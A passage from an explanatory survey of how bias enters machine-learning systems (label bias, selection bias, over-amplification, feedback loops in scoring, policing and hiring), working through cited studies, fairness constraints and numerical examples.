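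*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an outside assumption can help identify the source of bias. One of its invented datasets records how many men and women with different degrees received a favourable label.

| Degree | Men with a favourable label | Women with a favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
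| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Treating these shares as exact, at least three explanations fit:

1. The labels are correct, and the men really were better qualified.
2. Men and women with the same degree are equally qualified, but someone changed the labels of a third of the qualified women. This would turn 75% into 50% and 100% into 67%.
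3. Men and women are equally likely to be qualified overall, but qualified women were only about 15% as likely as unqualified women to enter the dataset.

The first explanation involves no bias, the second involves label bias and the third involves selection bias. Each implies a different correction.

The data can rule out some combinations of assumptions. Suppose men and women are equally likely to be qualified overall, and the only problem is that annotators changed some labels at random within each group. Two-thirds of the women with doctorates have favourable labels, so annotators changed the labels of at most a third of the qualified women. At most 15 of the 37 women (41%) can then be qualified, far below the 71% of men, so these assumptions can't all be true.

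Even a combination that fits the data may leave a wide range of possibilities. In another of their datasets, 50 of 90 men and 40 of 90 women have favourable labels. If both groups are equally likely to be qualified and annotators changed labels at random within each group, the true share of qualified people in each group could be anything from a third to two-thirds.

Petersen and colleagues recommend getting the missing information from outside the dataset, by consulting experts, running a dedicated experiment or comparing the labels with another measure of the same thing. Obermeyer and colleagues used the third method, comparing medical costs with chronic conditions. Relabelling also adds outside information, since it assumes that the new annotators judge the posts correctly.

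Methods that work without true labels still need an assumption to make a correction. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes an audit for models that outline objects in images. The audit finds pixels where the model's confident prediction differs from the annotation and compares how often this happens in each group. It can detect that annotators drew larger outlines for one group than for another, but someone must choose which style of outline to treat as correct before the method can change anything. Such an audit would also miss the mislabelled greeting, because that model's predictions match the annotations for every post.

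### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

Under strong enough assumptions, a developer can recover the best classifier from biased data without correcting any labels. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for empirical risk minimisation with an equal opportunity constraint, which requires the model to accept the same share of favourably labelled people in each group.

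Suppose 750 job applicants belong to group A and 250 to group B. The best possible classifier accepts 40% of each group; 90% of the applicants it accepts are suitable, and 90% of those it rejects are unsuitable. It accepts 100 applicants from group B, of whom 90 are suitable. Now suppose past recruiters recorded 60% of group B's suitable applicants as unsuitable. Only 36 of those 100 are now labelled suitable, so a model that only minimises its average error will reject everyone in group B, because rejecting the 100 removes 64 recorded errors and adds 36.

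Equal opportunity prevents this outcome because a model that rejects all of group B must then also reject all of group A, which adds 240 recorded errors and removes only 28 in group B. The best classifier satisfies the constraint even on the biased data, because it accepts 86% of the applicants recorded as suitable in each group (36 of 42 in group B and 270 of 315 in group A).

In general, let r be group B's share of the population and η the error rate of the best classifier. Let ν be the share of the group's positive examples that annotators mislabel as negative, and let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of its positive and negative examples that enter the data at all. The constrained method recovers the best classifier if

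(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first condition ensures that rejecting everyone is worse than using the best classifier, and the second does the same for accepting everyone. In the example, the two left-hand sides are 0.53 and 0.83. If group B made up 60% of applicants and the best classifier were wrong 30% of the time, the first left-hand side would be −0.10, and the constrained model would reject everyone. Both conditions hold for any amount of mislabelling or missing data in the model if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier's error rate is below a third.

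The theorem also assumes that the best classifier accepts the same share of both groups and is equally accurate for both. This means that the groups are equally likely to be suitable, which rules out a real difference between them. The training data must be unlimited, and the data for group A must be unbiased. Annotators' mistakes must also fall at random among group B's positive examples. In the moderation example they all fall on posts with the greeting, so the theorem does not apply. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints and data distributions, but still requires the best classifier to be fair.

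### When a constraint makes matters worse

Equalised odds, which also requires equal false-positive rates, can fail on the same data. In the recruitment example, the best classifier accepts 31% (64 of 208) of the group B applicants whom the recruiters recorded as unsuitable, but only 7% of those in group A. Most of group B's apparent false positives are suitable people with the wrong label, yet equalised odds would rule out the best classifier because of them.

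Demographic parity requires the model to accept the same share of each group, whatever the labels. Favier and colleagues show that it can move a model closer to the fair one under label bias but further from it under selection bias. Suppose a dataset should contain 100 women with strong applications, 90 of them suitable, and 100 with weak applications, 10 of them suitable. The same proportions hold for men. A fair model gives every strong applicant a 90% chance of being suitable and every weak one a 10% chance, so its average prediction is 50% for both sexes.

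If annotators mislabel some of the suitable women, the women's applications stay the same, and the fair model still gives them an average score of 50%. If half of the suitable women are missing from the data instead, the women's applications consist of 55 strong ones and 95 weak ones, and the fair model's average score is 39% for women and 50% for men. A developer who forces these averages to be equal will push the women's scores above their true values.

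Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity under mislabelling as well, but in the recruitment example it recovers the best classifier, which accepts 40% of each group on the biased data too. Their objection is sound when people are missing from the data.

Reweighting group B to match group A's share of positive labels works for selection bias or label bias alone, but when both are present, their effects on that share can cancel out. Suppose 20 of 80 people in group B are suitable. If 40 of the 60 unsuitable people are missing from the data and annotators mislabel half of the suitable ones, the data contain 10 positive labels among 40 people. The recorded share is 25%, the same as the true share, so reweighting does nothing.

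| Method | Suitable people missing | Suitable people mislabelled | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | can recover | can recover | can recover |
| Equalised odds | can recover | fails | fails |
| Demographic parity | fails | can recover | fails |
| Reweighting by label | can recover | can recover | can fail |

These results hold only under the assumptions above, and experiments do not match them perfectly. Favier and colleagues tested several methods on artificial data. A method that reduced disparities during training did well under label bias and poorly under selection bias, which fits the theory. But a reweighting method designed for selection bias did worse than expected there, and they could not fully explain why.

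In an experiment by Michael Wick and others, one method measured the disparity on a separate, unbiased sample without labels, and it continued to work as selection bias increased. A developer who suspects selection bias may therefore benefit from a representative sample of the target population, even an unlabeled one.

### Data bias profiles

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of different problems by adding them to seven existing datasets, one of which they used with two different attributes. In some experiments they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unaltered. For people whose true outcomes were favourable, the table shows the gap between the groups in the share the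 model identified. The last column shows how well the other features reveal a person's group, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and attribute | Original data | Group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All changed | How well features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
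| Reoffending, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rates, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the disadvantaged group entirely widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight cases, and narrowed it in one. Changing all the favourable labels widened it significantly in six. The effect of changing labels was largest where other features revealed people's group, because the model could then learn a separate rule for the group with the wrong labels. Where those features revealed little about group, the model had to apply much the same rule to everyone. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports the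 same pattern in medical images when 25% of one group's positive cases were deliberately mislabelled.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised under-representation in training data. Their experiments support this for the datasets they used, but not as a general rule. Under-representation does little harm when the same rule works for both groups, as the example of the two thresholds showed, and this may be true of most of these datasets. It was clearly not true in speech recognition, where adding African American English to the training data reduced the disparity. The result also depends on the measure. Removing women from the income data increased the gap in a random forest's balanced accuracy, which counts errors on both outcomes, from 0.01 to 0.11.

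They also report that, with 20% of the favourable labels changed, the gap was smaller in six of the eight cases when the disadvantaged group was left out of the training data. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Only the difference for income by marital status, 0.13, was more than twice its standard deviation.

From these experiments they developed the data bias profile, a short numerical summary of a dataset. It has three measures:

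- The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- The separation difference shows how much better a model distinguishes favourable from unfavourable labels for the advantaged group, and is meant to detect label bias.
- The proxy measure is the one in the last column of the table.

When the researchers added one problem at a time, the corresponding measure usually changed and the other two stayed nearly constant. In the reoffending data, however, changing the labels barely affected the separation difference. A profile can also help in choosing a remedy. Removing the feature most closely related to marital status greatly reduced the disparity in the income data, but the same step made almost no difference in the employment data, where the features revealed little about race.

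The profile still has the identification problem. A large separation difference can mean that annotators made more mistakes about one group, or that the group's outcomes are harder to predict. A small difference can also be misleading. In the greeting example, the model separates the recorded labels perfectly for both groups, so the measure is zero. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ, and they set no threshold for how much bias is too much.

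They hope developers will use such profiles to document compliance with the EU's AI Act. Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These duties therefore cover both selection bias and label bias, but the Act does not prescribe a test for either. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026.

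## How the sources combine in deployed systems

In deployed systems, one source of bias often contributes to another. A model trained on too few examples can treat a difference in wording as a difference in ability. A model trained on slightly biased labels can make heavily biased predictions, which then influence the people who write the next labels. Shah and colleagues observe that label bias and selection bias interact so often that they can be hard to tell apart. Developers rarely publish the data needed to trace these interactions in deployed systems, so most of the evidence comes from experiments and simulations.

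### Science answers by English learners

On California's state science test, grade 8 students write short answers, which human raters score 0, 1 or 2. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this scoring and examined how the models scored students who were still learning English. They used real exam data but did not study a scoring system in use.

Learners wrote about 14% of the answers. On the median question, only 3.76% of their answers earned the top score, so top-scoring learner answers made up about 0.5% of all answers. Learners also wrote differently from other students with the same score. Given one answer from each group, a simple classifier could pick out the learner's 79% to 83% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the groups express the same knowledge in different styles. This is plausible, though two answers with the same score can differ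 in content.

The training data contains hardly any good answers in the learners' style, so the model can come to treat the other students' style as a sign of a good answer and underrate learners who know the material. The difference in style would do little harm if the data contained plenty of good answers in both styles. Together, the difference in style and the scarcity of examples produce over-amplification. This is not selection bias in the strict sense, since the training and test answers come from the same population in the same proportions.

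Wang and colleagues measure amplification as the growth in the gap between the groups' shares of top scores. For each group, let FP be the share of answers that the model wrongly raises to the top score, and FN the share that it wrongly lowers from it. The model then changes the group's share of top scores by FP − FN. With N for non-learners and L for learners,

amplification = (FP_N − FN_N) − (FP_L − FN_L) = (FP_N − FP_L) + (FN_L − FN_N)

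So amplification is the difference in false positives plus the difference in false negatives. Suppose raters give the top score to 25% of non-learners' answers and 8% of learners'. The model wrongly raises 4% of non-learners' answers to the top score and wrongly lowers 3% from it, while for learners it raises 1% and lowers 2%. It gives the top score to 26% of non-learners' answers and 7% of learners', so the gap grows from 17 points to 19. The formula gives the same 2-point increase, (4 − 1) + (2 − 3) = 2. Lowering 2% of all learners' answers means that a quarter of their answers that earned the top score lose it, compared with 12% for non-learners.

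The identity holds for any scoring model, whatever causes its errors. To find out whether scarcity was the cause, Wang and colleagues added more top-scoring answers by learners. They chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each and trained a BERT model on 1% of the training data, or roughly 1,400 answers per question. By their counts, only about 5 to 26 of these would have been top-scoring answers by learners. They then added 20 such answers in one of four ways:

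- real answers that they had held back
- copies of the ones already in the data
- paraphrases of those by GPT-4o
- synthetic answers, for which GPT-4o took the content of another student's top-scoring answer and rewrote it in the style of a real learner's (a second model discarded those that looked artificial)

The table shows the amplification in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | Synthetic answers |
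|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

Without extra answers, the model widened the gap on every question, by 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size. Copies and paraphrases reduced this amplification little on average, presumably because they contain almost no new information about how good learners write. Real answers reduced it by about a quarter and synthetic ones by almost half, and accuracy hardly changed. The advantage of synthetic over real answers comes mostly from question 5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the synthetic answers were clearer examples of strong content in a learner's style. On question 4, neither real nor synthetic answers reduced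 amplification, so scarcity probably doesn't fully explain it.

Synthetic answers could also introduce new bias. GPT-4o may exaggerate how learners write, and another model would then be trained on that stereotype. No rater scores the rewritten answers, which automatically receive the top score. The raters' scores are also assumed to be correct, so the experiment would not show whether raters mark learners down for their English.

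### Three sources compared in toxicity detection

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, tried to rank several sources of bias by their effect on fairness in one task, detecting toxic comments. They fine-tuned the language models BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa on data from a collection of about 400,000 online comments, in which crowd workers had marked the gender, race or religion of the people each comment was about. They concluded that over-amplification had the largest effect, followed closely by selection bias, and that stereotypes in the models' representations mattered less. They did not test label bias because they had no information about the annotators.

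This ranking does not carry over to the four sources as Shah and colleagues define them. Elsafoury and colleagues measure "selection bias" as the difference between groups in the share of comments labelled toxic, and "overamplification" as the difference in the number of comments about each group. Both are properties of the training data, before a model has amplified anything. The groups are also those the comments are about, who may not have written them.

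The correlations behind the ranking are weak evidence. For ALBERT, the gap in false-positive rates had a correlation of 0.984 with the first measure and 0.988 with the second. Each correlation was calculated across only three attributes (gender, race and religion), and both measures rank religion first, race second and gender last. Elsafoury and colleagues acknowledge that none of the correlations is significant.

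Their experiments with remedies are more informative. In one, they swapped the words for each group, so that a comment about Black people also appeared as a comment about white and Asian people. In another, they generated extra toxic comments until the share of toxic comments was about the same for every group. They also combined the two. They then changed the group named in a comment and recorded how much the predicted probability of toxicity moved. The table gives this change in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

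| Attribute | Original data | Words swapped | Toxic shares equalised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.07 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Race | 2.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Religion | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Swapping words helped, while equalising only the share of toxic comments in each group usually made matters worse. Elsafoury and colleagues suspect that equalising backfired because it raised each group's toxic share from between 5% and 20% to about half, which led the models to flag more harmless comments. Swapping left the overall toxic share low. It also gave every group the same number of comments, the same share of toxic ones and the same contexts, so its success does not show which of these differences between groups had caused the harm.

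The test may also have favoured this remedy. *Thesis Distillation* (Elsafoury, 2023) points out that the researchers had built the test data by swapping words in the same way. The choice of test data made a large difference to the same models' results. BERT's detection rates for toxic comments about men and about women differed by 11.1 percentage points on the original test comments and by 3.6 on the swapped ones. Swapping is also hard to apply when a comment identifies a group only indirectly, such as by a person's name.

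Removing stereotypes from the representations before fine-tuning mostly did not improve fairness, in line with the earlier work on whether associations carry over to decisions. Removing them after fine-tuning left the models performing little better than guessing.

A developer may still have a practical reason to accept a representation full of stereotypes. Elsafoury reports that word embeddings trained on social media, including the forums 4chan and 8chan, were better for detecting hate speech than embeddings trained on Wikipedia or news, presumably because they contained more of the relevant vocabulary. On a scale of how closely an embedding associates groups with swear words, the embedding trained on 4chan and 8chan scored 0.88 for women, compared with 0.29 for one trained on Google News. Elsafoury found no consistent relationship between these scores and accuracy, so the association with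 swear words may only be a side effect of the text that makes the embedding useful.

### Balancing that creates a new bias

Equalising the toxic shares went wrong partly because it changed something else in the data. Correcting a sample's make-up can cause a similar problem. Suppose a company wants a model that separates positive from negative reviews. It has 900 reviews by younger customers and 100 by older ones, and half of each group's reviews are positive. To balance the ages, it keeps 500 of the younger customers' reviews and collects 400 more by older customers from a website where people mostly post praise.

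| Data | Older, positive | Older, negative | Younger, positive | Younger, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before balancing | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450 |
| After balancing | 410 | 90 | 250 | 250 |

Every label is correct and the ages are now balanced, but 82% of the older customers' reviews are positive, so balancing the ages has replaced one selection bias with another. A model that recognises older customers by their vocabulary will tend to amplify this new bias by classifying their reviews as positive when the wording is unclear, and the company will miss many of their complaints.

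Shah and colleagues warn of this effect and see it in early attempts to detect mental health conditions from social media. By their account, models meant to distinguish post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from depression mainly picked up differences in users' age and gender, and little language that reflected the conditions. Such a model can do well on test data with the same differences but be useless in a clinic whose PTSD and depression patients are similar in age and gender.

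The company can avoid the problem by balancing age and sentiment together. Each positive review by an older customer would get a weight of 250/410, or about 0.61, and each negative one a weight of 250/90, or about 2.8. This requires knowing what share of each group's reviews should be positive. If older customers really are more satisfied, forcing the shares to be equal will make the model underestimate their satisfaction.

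### People who learn from a biased model

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a small error from people to a model and then to other people.

1. Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.
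2. A neural network trained on these 5,000 judgements chose "more sad" for 65% of new arrays.
3. Fifty other people first judged arrays alone and chose "more sad" 50% of the time. For another 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. In the last 50 of these, their initial answers were "more sad" 61% of the time.

People gave their initial answers before seeing the network's choice for that array, so they were not simply copying it but had learned to see the faces as sadder.

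To test whether people would influence one another in the same way, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with participants who had studied the first group's answers. These participants chose "more sad" 55% of the time, and the people who then saw these answers hardly changed their own. In two further versions, the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's in one and a person's answers as an AI's in the other. In both, the share of "more sad" answers reached about 55% by the end. The network's influence therefore depended both on its more slanted answers and on people's belief that they came from an AI.

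The researchers also trained the network on other sets of labels to find out why it had exaggerated the error.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Excess of "more sad" in the labels | Excess in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct except for a slight slant | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
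| Random with a slight slant | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

With random labels, the network gave the more common answer every time, as the most accurate model did for the unclear photographs of cooks. The participants' judgements are an intermediate case, since their figures imply that they called about 66% of the sad arrays and 40% of the happy ones "more sad". A network that could perfectly separate the two kinds of array would have followed the majority in each case and shown no bias. Label bias turned into over-amplification because the labels were noisy and the network could not fully separate the two kinds of array.

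Another experiment, unlike the one with the arrays, compared groups of people. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed white men. Participants were asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing any of the generated images and 38% of the time afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28% to 27%.

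These experiments did not test the whole loop, because nobody trained a second model on the changed judgements. They also did not establish how long the effect lasts. The influence can also be beneficial. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People said it had influenced them more than a biased algorithm had, although the two algorithms' effects were equally large.

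### Police patrols and the data they produce

In predictive policing, a model's predictions help decide where police collect new data. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined this using an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to US police departments. They gave it drug-crime records from Oakland, California, where police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

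The algorithm picked areas for extra patrols on each day of 2011. These patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the estimated rates of drug use were similar. This is label bias, because recorded crime is a proxy for crime, and also selection bias, because police record more crime in the places they visit.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would increase recorded crime by 20% wherever they were sent, and added the extra crimes to the data. The algorithm increasingly predicted that crime was concentrated in the areas it had already picked. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the research group that published the work online, adds that this would happen even if the original records were representative. This part of the argument does not depend on accurate estimates of drug use.

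The study is a simulation. The Markup (2021) notes that it did not use predictions PredPol had made for police, and that independent reviews were scarce because companies had not released their raw data. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company replied that it excluded drug crimes from its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively.

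*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves a stronger result for a simplified city with two areas and one officer. It represents the crime records as an urn, with a red ball for each crime recorded in area A and a black ball for each one in area B.

1. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back.
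2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

If the urn contains n_A red and n_B black balls, and the crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the next ball added is red with probability

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Suppose the areas have the same crime rate but the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls. The next ball then has a 60% chance of being red, so A still appears to have more crime in the records. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100% over time, even though a fair division would send it about 52%.

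Including crimes that residents report can prevent this extreme result, because the records no longer depend only on where the officer goes. Some exaggeration remains. If the crime rates are 10% in area A and 20% in the other area, and both kinds of record count equally, area A should get 33% of the patrols, but by Ensign and colleagues' formula it gets 27%. With rates of 10% and 11%, it gets 46.4% instead of 47.6%, which would hardly matter in practice. If the model uses only reported crimes, the loop disappears. PredPol's reply is therefore reasonable for crimes that victims usually report, as long as people in different areas report them at the same rate.

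Ensign and colleagues also found a simple correction. The department discards each record of an officer-discovered crime with a probability equal to the area's share of patrols. Suppose the officer goes to A on 900 days and to B on 100, and finds a crime on 10% of visits to each. The officer records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves 9 from each area, which correctly shows that the rates are equal. In simulations with the Oakland data, the same correction brought PredPol's predictions close to the true rates.

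The correction deals with selection bias but not label bias. It assumes that officers find crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to the true rates. If people in one area report fewer crimes because they distrust the police, or if officers there make arrests for behaviour that officers ignore elsewhere, the corrected records will still be wrong.

### Several biased models in one system

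Some newer systems pass a case through several language models, and each can add its own bias. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how such biases combine. They introduced the biases through hidden instructions to favour one sex in borderline cases, so the study shows how biases interact but not where they come from.

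The task was to predict which of 395 students would pass mathematics. One language model summarised patterns in the data and a second made a prediction. If the second agreed with a conventional statistical model, the system used the statistical model's answer. Otherwise, a third language model acted as judge. The table shows how far predicted failure rates shifted in favour of female students, in percentage points. The first column gives the sum of the effects of biasing each of the three language models separately, and the second gives the effect of biasing all three at once.

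| Language model | Sum of separate effects | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 19.4 | 14.3 |

The combined effect was smaller than the sum in three of the five cases, but Wu and colleagues emphasise the result for Gemini 3, where it was almost twice the sum. The system's design helps explain this large effect. When only the predictor is biased, its biased answers conflict with the statistical model and go to an unbiased judge. When the judge is also biased, it lets them through. Testing each part of a system separately can therefore give a poor estimate of the bias in the whole system.

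### A hiring system in court

Outsiders may be able to establish little about the sources of bias in a deployed system, as a lawsuit over hiring software shows. In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from Workday, whose software many employers use to process job applications, discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and every employer turned him down. In May 2025, a federal judge in California gave preliminary permission for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

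The ruling addressed only whether these applicants had enough in common to bring the claim together, not whether the tools treated older people worse. One of Mobley's rejections arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that software was involved but not that it was biased.

The complaint alleges that biased training data is to blame, but this is unproven. Even if the tools scored older applicants lower, several sources could be responsible. The labels could have come from employers' prejudiced past decisions, or the training data could have included few older employees. Older applicants might describe the same skills in different words. A cut-off score could also turn a small difference in ratings into a large difference in interview rates. To distinguish these sources, an investigator would need the scores, the training labels and the later job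 performance of the people hired. Nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have performed, so hiring data has the same feedback problem as policing data.

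## Whether four sources are enough

The argument for the taxonomy has three steps: bias is a departure from an ideal distribution; it enters a predictive system through the sample, the labels, the representation or the fitting process; and a developer who knows where it entered can choose a better remedy. Critics have challenged each step. Large language models test the argument further, because developers train them in several stages and for many uses at once.

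### Who sets the ideal distribution

Shah and colleagues' example of women in computing shows how much this choice matters. Suppose women hold a quarter of computing jobs, and a system that writes sentences about programmers uses "she" in 35% of them, up from 20% in an earlier version. The table gives the system's score as a log-likelihood ratio, where zero is a perfect match.

| Ideal | Target for "she" | Score | Result |
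|---|---|---|---|
| Present share | 25% | −0.67 | uses "she" too often |
| Equal share | 50% | 0.71 | uses "she" too rarely |
| Movement towards an equal share | none | none | better than the earlier version |

Each ideal suits some purpose. A company that generates realistic test records for payroll software may want the present share, while a publisher of careers material for schools may want an equal one. People who want different shares can still agree on a direction, up to a point. If a system uses "she" 10% of the time, those who want 25%, 40% or 50% can all agree to raise the figure, but above 25% they start to disagree. They also cannot tell from a direction alone whether a system is biased, only whether one version is better than another.

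In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) report that US regulators and courts had no uniform way of measuring unlawful bias in areas such as housing and employment. Courts recognise disparate treatment, in which someone treats a person worse because of a trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a group. A developer who adjusts predictions by sex to avoid disparate impact may face a claim of disparate treatment.

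People who disagree about the ideal can still agree that selection bias or over-amplification is present, because selection bias is a difference between two actual populations and over-amplification is a difference between predictions and training labels. They may not agree about label bias or semantic bias, which are departures from what the labels or associations ought to be.

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) criticise research on bias more broadly. They read 146 papers about bias in systems that process written text and found that many did not explain what was harmful, to whom or why. About 16% gave vague motivations or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on performance instead. Thirty papers cited allocational harms, in which a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, but only four proposed a way to measure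 or reduce them. Many others measured stereotypes and only imagined their effects on CV screening, for example.

The word "bias" hid these differences, as in the studies of taggers and toxicity detectors on African American English. The tagging studies only reported a gap in performance. The toxicity studies also described harms that such a gap could cause: people might come to see the dialect more negatively, platforms might remove more of its speakers' posts, and speakers might have to change how they write.

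Shah and colleagues' framework contains a partial answer, although they did not write it as a reply (Blodgett and colleagues cite it). Its first instruction is to specify a target population and an ideal distribution. They leave that choice to the user so that the framework can accommodate "evolving standards and norms". A developer who follows the instruction at least states an assumption that many of the 146 papers left unstated.

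However, a developer can state an ideal distribution without justifying it, and the distribution covers only the outcomes the developer thought to count. Suppose the system above uses "she" for exactly half the programmers but makes most of the women juniors who need help from men. The system meets the ideal for pronouns but still demeans women. The developer could add seniority as a second outcome, but noticing that seniority matters requires the kind of reasoning Blodgett and colleagues ask for.

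Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023) also point out in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP* that technical remedies assume a system should exist in the first place. They give the example of models that infer race from surnames and postcodes, which businesses can use to illegally collect information on ethnicity. Such a model would not be harmless even if it were equally accurate for every group and had no predictive bias.

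### What other lists add

Other researchers have divided the sources of bias differently. Hovy and Prabhumoye keep the four sources and add research design. Suresh and Guttag list seven, including representation bias, which is close to selection bias, and learning bias, which overlaps with over-amplification. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, survey the many meanings of "bias" and propose several new terms. The NIST publication sorts bias into statistical, systemic and human categories. The table shows the main additions and the closest match among the four sources.

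| Addition | Proposed or used by | What it covers | Closest of the four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research design | Hovy and Prabhumoye | what researchers choose to study, such as English | selection bias, in part |
| Historical bias | Suresh and Guttag | harm from accurate data about an unjust world | semantic bias, for language |
| Measurement bias | Suresh and Guttag | features or labels that reflect reality less well for some groups | label bias, for labels |
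| Aggregation bias | Suresh and Guttag | one model for groups that need different ones | usage difference, for language |
| Evaluation bias | Suresh and Guttag | test data unlike the people a system serves | selection bias |
| Deployment bias | Suresh and Guttag | use of a model for something it was not designed to do | none |
| Specification bias | Hellström and colleagues | the choice of features, outcome and categories | label bias, for proxy targets |
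| Inherited bias | Hellström and colleagues | faults in one model that supplies inputs to another | semantic bias, for embeddings |
| Systemic bias | Schwartz and colleagues | institutional practices that favour some groups | none |
| Human bias | Schwartz and colleagues | errors of judgement by people who build, label or use a system | label bias, for annotators |

Several of these entries only subdivide the four sources, but others cover biases that the four miss, including bias in how features are measured. Suresh and Guttag describe factories where supervisors count workers' errors but monitor one site more closely than another. Suppose workers at both sites make ten errors a month, and supervisors record eight at the first site and four at the second. A model that predicts accidents from recorded errors will overestimate the risk at the first site unless it can take the site into account.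 This problem can arise even when the data include every worker and every accident, so that there is no selection or label bias. It also doesn't involve language or a difference that grew during fitting.

The four sources also don't cover languages for which nobody builds a model. In describing research design bias, Elsafoury and Abercrombie say that researchers study English because there is so much English data, and that their work then produces more of it. Predictive bias requires predictions, so a language with no model has no predictive bias. If a housing office applies an English-only model to requests in Somali, the result is selection bias. If the office instead declares that the model is only for requests in English, Somali speakers are no longer part of the target population and the selection bias disappears by definition, though those tenants may still wait longer for a repair.

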